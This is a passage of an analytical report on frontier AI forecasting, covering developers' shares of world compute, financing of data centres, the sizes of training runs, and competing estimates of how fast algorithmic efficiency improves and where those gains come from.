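| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Use of smaller sites outside its main data centres |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 18%, within the 15 to 20% that Epoch AI estimated in May. On the lower estimate of 12 million in operation, their share is 24%.

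Five hyperscalers owned 71% of the stock of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But a company's chips don't necessarily go to its own AI lab. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents some of it to Anthropic.

Anthropic's estimated compute grew 5.7-fold, from 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later, but this growth rate is too unreliable to use in a forecast. Epoch AI worked out the earlier figure from spending and the later one from OpenAI's memo, and Anthropic's reported cloud spending rose only 2.7-fold between the two years. Cheaper chips and a late surge in capacity could explain some of the gap.

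### Growing faster than the industry

A developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's stock if the developer takes a larger share of that stock. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents that xAI had been using. This gave Anthropic more computing power without adding to the world's stock.

There is a limit to this, and Epoch AI illustrates it with a simple example. Suppose two developers have 20% of the world's compute between them, and their compute grows 4-fold a year while the stock grows 3-fold. Their share after t years is

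20% × (4/3)^t

The developers' share doubles every ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years, so it reaches 40% after 2.4 years and 80% after 4.8. Soon after that it nears 100%, and the developers' computing power can grow only as fast as the whole industry's unless chip production accelerates.

The example assumes that the stock keeps tripling every year, which is faster than the 1.8- to 2.5-fold growth that seems likely on average to 2030. Slower production uses up the headroom sooner if developers still try to quadruple their compute:

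| World stock grows | Share reaches 40% after | Share reaches 80% after |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 2.5× a year | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 1.8× a year | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |

An 80% share is a generous upper bound for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, because Google and Meta want chips for their own models and many other customers have long-term contracts. Going from 20% to 80% over five years would by itself multiply the two developers' compute by 4, or 1.32-fold a year. If the stock grows 1.8- to 2.5-fold a year, their combined compute can grow at most about 2.4- to 3.3-fold a year on average to the end of 2030. If their share doesn't change, it will grow 1.8- to 2.5-fold a year. One of them could grow faster by taking share from the other, but a forecast in which both quadruple their compute every year until 2030 must also assume that chip production speeds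 up a lot.

Once the headroom is gone, 4-fold annual growth requires spending on chips to roughly triple every year, even if performance per dollar improves by 30% a year. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to dramatically accelerate the whole economy.

OpenAI internally forecasts that it will have data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025. More efficient chips could raise the growth in its computing power to about 3.5-fold a year.

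### Who pays?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that one gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, expanding OpenAI's capacity from 1.9 to 12 gigawatts would cost about $500 billion. Renting lets a developer spread out its payments, but someone still has to fund the capacity up front.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that lenders committed nearly $50 billion to a construction programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Of this debt, $34.5 billion is for Google's TPUs and $15.2 billion is for five data centres. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, up to a limit, and Google supports the data-centre leases in a similar way. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be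 the immediate constraint on frontier developers.

That conclusion seems right for the near term, but the financing is weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic than the total suggests. Broadcom and Google profit from the deployment, so their guarantees are partly a way to make sales. The $4.5 billion that investors lent without Broadcom's support is a better test. They charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the supported debt, partly because they get repaid last.

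Anthropic has since become much richer. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, and it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). It had already reported $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June. Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter while OpenAI's losses deepened, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so Anthropic's success with lenders isn't a reliable guide to what OpenAI can raise.

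Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) also adds up the computing contracts in the prospectus, and puts the total at between $782 billion and $807 billion, a mixture of minimum payments, maximums and estimates. The five largest would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the capacity arrives, compared with third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts. After early 2027, for example, it can end its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters report that put expected spending at $518 billion or more over a decade, with about 80% of it non-cancellable or due regardless of use.

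The hyperscalers, which build much of this capacity, are running short of spare cash. Epoch AI finds that their operating cash flow has grown about 23% a year, far more slowly than their capital spending. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $1.2 billion in the year to the first quarter of 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026).

Analysts expect spending to grow little after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. That resembles the scenario in which spending is flat after 2027 and the stock grows 2.0-fold a year on average. But the consensus has been unreliable recently. The Next Web reports that the forecast for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to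 $730 billion by July. There seems to be enough money for rapid growth through 2027, but growth after that depends on revenue that the developers have not yet earned.

### Serving, experiments and final training

Serving users has taken a growing share of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users, so research and development got 74%. In 2025 it got only about half. If OpenAI's total compute grew 4.5-fold during 2025, its compute for research and development grew only about 3-fold. (This is approximate, because the percentages are for spending over a whole year.)

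Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 44% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Its spending on training, research and internal use of its own models rose about 5-fold, to at least $5.9 billion, while its total compute spending rose 3.8-fold. Anthropic was using most of its compute for this other work even though it said customers wanted more compute than it had available.

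Final training runs account for a small part of AI companies' spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the FLOP used to train each company's released models, converted this into dollars using chip speeds and rental prices, and divided by the company's total spending on research and development compute. The estimated share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. It was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for things like experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

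If OpenAI's proportion was still about 10% in 2025, final training runs used about 5% of its compute, or roughly half a percent of the compute operating worldwide. A fraction that small can change quickly, because OpenAI could double both it and the training compute of its models without obtaining more chips.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller

The largest training runs grew about 5-fold a year for a long time, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, that rate would have multiplied training compute by 56. But most of the best-performing models released in that period used less than 3 times as much training compute as GPT-4. The models with the most training compute weren't always the most capable, so the 5-fold trend overstates how fast training compute grew for the models that capability forecasts are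 about.

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released a few months earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each earlier GPT generation had been about 100 times larger than the last, and continuing the pattern would have required 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

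Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the stage that follows it. They then learned to get much more from post-training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this allowed developers to reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needed $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time than was practical with competitors close behind.

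OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $8 billion in 2025, so GPT-5's smaller training run doesn't mean that the company was using less compute overall.

Developers can't keep improving models through reinforcement learning for long without larger training runs. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows 10-fold every four months, a rate that Epoch AI cites, it matches pre-training compute in eight months. Further increases then make the whole run substantially larger. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

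OpenAI had enough chips for a much larger training run by the end of 2025. A quarter of its 1.74 million H100e, running for 100 days at 25% of peak speed, would provide about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer with this much slack can increase the size of its runs faster than its stock of chips grows, at least for a while.

There appear to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether this has happened. Epoch AI wrote in May that it had limited data on closed frontier models beyond early 2025. It is reasonable to assume that, over several years, the compute used in training runs grows about as fast as the developer's total compute. For any single model, an estimate based on that assumption could easily be several times too high or too low.

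Safety concerns can also keep developers from using the compute they have for training. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026 for this reason. In November, after Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. During a pause, a developer can use many of its chips to serve customers, and new chips can keep arriving. If a developer's compute grows 3-fold a year, a training run postponed by six months could be 1.7 times as large.

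## How fast is algorithmic efficiency improving, and why do estimates disagree?

Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains range from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year. The competing growth rates for chips were closer together, at 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold. Over five years, a 3-fold annual gain compounds to a factor of 243, and a 10-fold gain to 100,000.

The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things and call them all algorithmic progress. But even estimates of the same thing have wide error bars, because nobody can observe efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from each model's release date, training compute and some measure of its capability. They do this in one of two ways.

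### Following one capability level

The simpler method fixes a level of capability and tracks the least training compute needed to reach it. Suppose the first model to reach some benchmark score used 10²⁵ FLOP, and 18 months later another model reached it with 10²⁴. The compute required fell 10-fold over that period, which is 10^(12/18), or about 4.6-fold, a year.

With a real dataset, the researcher picks a score, lists the models that reach it in order of release, and keeps only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the remaining compute figures over time gives the rate. The researcher repeats this for other scores and takes the average or median rate.

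The method's main advantage is that it assumes very little about how capability depends on compute. But only a few models set a record at any one score, so a single bad compute estimate can change the answer a lot. If the later model in the example really used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the rate drops from 4.6 to 2.2. These errors don't cancel out, because keeping only the lowest compute figures tends to select underestimates.

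Short gaps between releases make the problem worse. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that this pair implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, a year. More likely, the two companies had methods of different quality at the same time.

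### Fitting a formula to many models

The alternative is to fit one formula, which predicts performance from compute and date, to all the models at once. Models of different sizes from the same year show how much compute helps, and models of the same size from different years show how much performance has changed with time. Comparing the two effects gives the rate of efficiency improvement.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, starting from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

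L = L₀ + a/(q_N N)^α + b/(q_D D)^β

Here L is the model's error at predicting text, N is its size and D is the amount of training text. L₀, a, b, α and β are constants. The efficiency multipliers q_N and q_D are new, and each grows by a constant percentage every year. If q_D doubles, the model needs half as much text to reach the same error. Training compute depends on N and D, so the multipliers' growth rates determine how fast the compute requirement falls for a given error.

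This method doesn't require choosing a particular score. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that the fit in effect averages over many levels of performance. However, the method needs a lot of good data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. The formula also makes the gain the same at every scale, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes.

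A more basic difficulty is that training compute grew as methods improved. If nearly every later model is also bigger, researchers can't cleanly separate the effect of size from the effect of better methods, and quite different combinations of the two effects fit the data about equally well.

### The main estimates

*Algorithmic progress in language models* covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to 3, and it is the standard historical baseline. The original 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to gains of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a range of 2 to 6. That range now looks too narrow, because with updated data the interval widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year, although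 the central estimate stayed at 3.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with a broader measure of capability. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, then assumed that a model's score S depends on its training compute C as follows:

S = k ln C + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation differ in size but share methods. They then calculated b for other models and measured how fast it rose at the frontier. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

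This result is very sensitive to the slope, which comes from only 12 models. The first two Llama generations gave slopes of 0.18 and 0.20, and efficiency gains of 5-fold and 4-fold a year. Llama 3.1 gave a slope of 0.12 and a gain of 20-fold. A smaller slope implies a larger gain because frontier scores rose by about 0.55 points a year, which requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(0.55/k), where k is the slope. That factor is 16 with a slope of 0.20 and 98 with a slope of 0.12. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, efficiency must have improved by the remaining factor of 3.5 or 22. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1- to 50-fold a year.

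They also tried following fixed capability levels with the same scores. That gave rates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) instead used METR's time horizon to measure capability. Their estimate, as reported in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), works out to an efficiency gain of about 3.6-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 37.

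MIRI's estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year comes from tracking fixed capability levels across models released between 2023 and 2025. It measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The 16 is the median rate across capability levels, and the 60 is a weighted geometric mean. At an index score of 45, the fitted rate was 30,000-fold a year. Leaving out that level would lower the mean to about 25-fold but hardly change the median, so 16 is the better summary of the data. The MIRI researcher expected about a 20-fold improvement over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

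*The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, estimates algorithmic progress from what customers pay to run models. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, the paper uses only open-weight models, which anyone can in principle download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than their costs. Dividing the price decline for these models by the improvement in hardware, about 1.3-fold a year, leaves an efficiency gain of 3.2-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, earlier work in progress by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, gave a range of 3 to 10.

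Comparisons of individual models are cruder but easier to check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier, but it does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. Ho's essay describes how to estimate a rate of improvement from this comparison, using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The estimated efficiency gain is 2-fold to 5-fold a year, or roughly 30-fold to 3,000-fold over the five years.

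A comparison with an even older model gives a lower figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000. Hardware improving by 30% a year for seven years explains about a factor of 6 of this 600-fold drop. The remaining drop is about 1.9-fold a year, and some of that comes from keeping the chips busier rather than needing fewer FLOP.

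Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's essay is that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He stresses that this is a judgment and could change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | Data | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Compute for a given error at predicting text, pre-training only | 3× (95%: 1.5–64, updated data) |
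| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks; slope from 12 Llama models | Compute for a given capability score, at the frontier and without known distilled models | 6× (range 1–50) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | METR time horizons | Compute for a given time horizon | 3.6× (95%: 2–37) |
| MIRI | Models of 2023–2025, ten-benchmark index | Catch-up: least compute to match an earlier model | 16× to 60×; overall guess 20× (80%: 2–200) |
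| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open-weight models | Cost of running a model at a given score, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2× (90%: 1.5–6.8) |
| gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 | One pair, five years apart | Training compute for a given MMLU score | 2× to 5× |
| nanochat and GPT-2 | One pair, seven years apart | Training cost of GPT-2's level, after removing cheaper hardware | about 1.9× |
| Ho's best guess | Judgment from the literature, February 2026 | All training compute, including post-training | 10× (80%: 2–50) |

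The rows with rates near 3 measure different quantities, so they don't confirm each other.

### Learning from stronger models

The highest figures in the table are for catch-up efficiency, partly because of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model, although it could not have existed without the larger one. By that count, DistilBERT, an early example, had an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold, because it kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute.

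Distilled models therefore belong in catch-up estimates but not in frontier ones, and Ho and colleagues removed them from their main analysis. They could remove only the ones they knew about, and developers often don't disclose how they made their training data. If OpenAI partly trained gpt-oss-20b on the outputs of larger models, the comparison with GPT-3 also overstates progress at the frontier.

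Distillation affects the cost of running models too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation is the main reason for the 3-fold annual decline, because as the best models improve, developers distil them into small models that reach scores only a big model could reach before. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that some models get cheaper by reasoning more concisely, as Claude Sonnet 4 did compared with Claude Sonnet 3.7. A developer could do either without learning how to train a better frontier model.

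Catch-up can also look exaggerated when the first model to reach a score used compute inefficiently. xAI's Grok 3, the first model in MIRI's data to reach a score of 45, used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less. Anthropic must have developed its methods before Grok 3 came out. Grok 3 explains only part of the 30,000-fold figure, which stays in the thousands without it.

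### Training for the test

If developers train models specifically for benchmark tasks, scores rise faster than general ability, and researchers overestimate efficiency gains. New tests especially disadvantage older models. Few developers in 2023 were training models to act as agents, so an index that includes agent tasks makes 2023 models look weaker than they were, and progress since then look faster.

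Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates, because improvements carry over to other tasks to some extent. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the size of the effect. The effect doesn't apply to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which measures how well models predict text. That is an advantage of the older baseline, although prediction error is also further from what most forecasts are about.

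### Reasoning models

Estimates that end in 2023 miss reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, these models were as big an improvement as the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) on at least some benchmarks. Ho's essay puts the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10-fold on science and mathematics tests.

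A one-off gain like this raises the measured annual rate more when the period studied is short. Suppose all other improvements together amount to 3-fold a year. Over the single year when reasoning models arrived, the measured rate is 30-fold. Over three years that include the jump, it is about 6.5-fold a year. MIRI's data cover a short period that contains the whole jump, so projecting 16-fold or more a year into later years assumes that developers will keep finding improvements of similar size.

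Reasoning also moves some of the computation from training to use. One of the MIRI researcher's checks compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The newer model, which came seven and a half months later, beat the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40-fold a year. But it was more expensive to run because it wrote much longer answers. By definition, this is a 10-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, though a customer who cares about the total bill might not see it as progress.

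There is no reliable estimate of the trend for post-training more generally, because developers seldom publish how much compute they spend on it. Anthropic once gave a figure of 3-fold a year, but described it as an informal estimate and gave no reasoning.

### Missing compute figures

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked which facts were public for 62 selected models as of August 2026. Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including all those from 2026. METR had measured time horizons only for closed models, so just seven of the 62 had both a time horizon and a compute estimate. The sample doesn't include every model, but it shows why estimates based on time horizons have such wide intervals.

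Efficiency estimates depend on public compute figures, which were available for all 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample but are missing for some closed models. The estimates therefore rely heavily on companies that release their weights, and these may not have the best methods. Leaving out closed models can also distort catch-up rates. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, and it may have used less compute. If so, MIRI's line for that level starts too high and falls too steeply.

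None of the measured rates in the table covers the closed models of 2026, so we can't tell from them whether efficiency has recently started improving faster. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had accelerated suggests it may have, but the finding concerns only one company and isn't an estimate of A.

### Counting the same gain twice

Amodei's guess of 4-fold a year has a different problem. It includes better ways of running a model on the hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys many more. Difficulties in connecting them cut the figure to 40%, and its engineers get it back to 60%. Inside the company, this looks like a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. Outsiders see more chips running as well as before, so their estimates of the company's training compute already include that gain. Multiplying compute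 growth by Amodei's figure would therefore count the gain twice.

The same post calls a 4-fold rate sustained for seven years "nuts", since it would amount to a 16,000-fold gain. This objection is weaker than the one about double counting, because Amodei was guessing the current rate. He cited his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year and thought progress had probably sped up a lot since.

### Whitfill's objection

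The formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives every developer the same efficiency in a given year, but some have better methods than others. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows that these differences don't necessarily average out.

Suppose two developers train equally capable models in the same year, one using good methods and 10²⁴ FLOP, the other using poor methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. A researcher who assumes that both used the same methods will conclude that ten times as much compute made no difference. The researcher will then attribute too much of the progress over the years to better methods and overestimate the rate of algorithmic improvement. If the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, the researcher will underestimate that rate.

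Whitfill works this out for a simplified case that considers only the amount of training text. The rate of progress, as a logarithm, is then a ratio:

rate = β_year / β

The estimated rate of progress is a ratio. The numerator is the improvement from each passing year when the amount of text stays the same, and the denominator, β, is the improvement from using more text. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments that keep the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. If the experimental value is right and nothing else changes, the 2024 estimate of the rate is about nine times too high.

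This correction divides the logarithm of the annual gain by nine, so a gain of 2.7-fold a year would shrink to about 1.12-fold, or 12% a year. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the sizes of the models in its data.

Whitfill also ran simulations in which the true rate was 45% a year. The fitted rate was 93% when developers with better methods tended to use less text (a correlation of −0.5), and 16.5% when they tended to use more (a correlation of 0.5). These numbers depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume. The direction of the bias is also uncertain, because a company with better methods may not need to scale up as much to stay ahead, but companies with the biggest datasets may also have the best engineers.

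Ho accepts the criticism, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still thinks algorithmic efficiency is probably improving several-fold a year, because different approaches give fast rates, and both reports from AI companies and the comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 are consistent with those rates.

That comparison is good evidence against the full correction. At 1.12-fold a year, efficiency would have improved less than 2-fold between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, but the comparison implies at least 30-fold. Similarly, the nanochat example shows a gain of about 95-fold in seven years, while the corrected rate predicts about 2-fold. Both examples rely on benchmarks, and better-targeted training data can raise benchmark scores more than it improves text prediction, so they don't prove that the original 3-fold estimate was right. But they make it hard to believe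 that efficiency for practical tasks has improved by only 12% a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of the problem by estimating the effect of compute only among models with the same methods. But its second step still compares frontier models from different developers, so a change in which company is ahead can look like a change in the rate of progress.

### Which rate for which forecast?

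Catch-up rates are the right ones for predicting how soon other developers will match an existing model. Such predictions matter for laws that apply only to models above some amount of training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments would have to keep lowering these thresholds as efficiency improved, and cites rates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, it will take 10²⁴ in 4.2 years at 3-fold a year, 1.7 years at 16-fold and 1.1 years at 60-fold. Regulators should probably plan for a rate near 16-fold a year and take the risk of 60-fold seriously.

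Forecasts of how many AI systems a given stock of chips can run depend on how quickly running models becomes more efficient, about 3-fold a year. To estimate this rate for a model of AI systems that do AI research, Tadepalli pools *The Price of Progress* with three estimates of training efficiency and gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. One of the three training estimates counts only gains that don't depend on scale, about 1.1-fold a year, and noticeably lowers the average. Someone budgeting for AI services should instead use the raw decline in prices, since customers also benefit from competition and cheaper chips.

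Predicting when a new capability will arrive requires the frontier rate, the A in E = C × A. The 6-fold estimate from Ho and colleagues is the closest match because it tracks frontier models and leaves out known distilled ones. The historical 3-fold estimate is probably too low for recent years because it excludes post-training. Ho's interval of 2 to 50 is a reasonable range for a forecast, since no one outside the leading companies knows enough to justify a narrower one.

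A forecaster also has to take the efficiency rate and the requirement gap from the same fit. Suppose the threshold is 1.1 points above today's best model on the Rosetta Stone scale, or two years of progress at the recent pace. With a slope of 0.20, the threshold requires 245 times as much effective compute as today's best model, and effective compute grows 16-fold a year. With a slope of 0.12, it requires about 9,600 times as much, and growth is 98-fold a year. Both fits give two years if past trends continue. Combining the smaller gap with the faster growth gives 1.2 years, which neither fit supports.

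## Where do the efficiency gains come from?

The cause of past efficiency gains affects whether they will continue at the same rate, but measuring the rate doesn't reveal the cause. Researchers may have made many small improvements to the algorithms. They may have found a few innovations whose benefit grows with training compute, so efficiency kept rising because training runs kept getting bigger. Or the algorithms may have changed little while developers trained on much better data.

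Small improvements alone seem insufficient to explain the efficiency gains. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. His best guess is that efficiency grows 10-fold a year, which would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient. The two designs are fairly similar, and Ho finds it hard to see how their differences could explain such a large gain.

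### Many small improvements

An ablation tests what an improvement contributes by removing it from a modern model and measuring how much extra compute the model then needs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran a series of ablations for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

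Their test model was a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They compared how much compute different versions needed to reach the same error at predicting text, a level that takes the modern version about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Most changes turned out to be worth little:

- A newer formula for the activation of each artificial neuron gave a gain of 1.17.
- A newer way of telling the model the order of the words gave 1.44.
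- Rescaling the numbers that flow through the network before each layer, rather than after it, gave 1.87.
- AdamW, the standard method of updating the parameters, gave 1.67 over an older method called SGD.
- Different schedules for adjusting the size of the updates made a difference of less than 5%.

The gains were smaller still in combination. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer that reversed four of the improvements at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

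They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older kind of network that reads text in order and carries forward a running summary. A Transformer can refer back to any earlier word directly. Multiplication predicted a gain of 21.7 over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9.

Swapping one part of a design at a time can exaggerate how much each part has improved, because the parts are suited to each other. A Model T engine, for example, would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Published gains are also biased upward, because papers that propose an improvement tend to report a larger benefit than later comparisons find. Adding up the gains that researchers announce each year would therefore overestimate progress.

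The 1.33 estimate is not very precise. It comes from curves fitted to many training runs, and comparing individual runs instead gives 2.7. With either estimate, the gain from these four improvements is far below 22,000.

Other small improvements could still matter. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes guesses that all such improvements since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, amount to less than a 10-fold gain, or about 30% a year. A commenter on his post listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach's team hadn't tested, including the Muon optimiser, which the commenter credits with a 2-fold gain. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that their study stops in mid-2023 and deliberately leaves out later innovations. The small gains it found are therefore only weak evidence about progress in 2026.

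### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained each design at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best results:

L − 1.9 = k C^(−α)

L and C are again prediction error and training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated error that no model can avoid. A larger α means the error falls faster as compute grows. α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM.

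The small difference between the Transformer's α of 0.093 and the LSTM's 0.067 has a large effect. To match a Transformer's error, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two amounts, so it grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39. Each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. The modern and Retro Transformers have nearly the same α, so the refinements since 2017 help about as much in a large model as in a small one.

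Extending the curves to the training compute of 2023 gives this breakdown:

| Change | Efficiency gain by 2023 | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total. Their gains are scale-dependent, meaning that they vary with training compute. "Everything else" includes a 2-fold allowance for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The total corresponds to about 2.1-fold a year over 11 years. Most commentary cites the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which gave a total gain of 6,930-fold, and the paper's conference abstract still gives that figure.

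The 88% figure could be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two papers in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs also grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but both are well above 2-fold.

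### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The "better balance" in the table corrected a mistake. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a big model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would use a model 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text.

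Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on should grow at about the same rate. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained. Later researchers traced an error in earlier work to experiments on very small models, incomplete parameter counts, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

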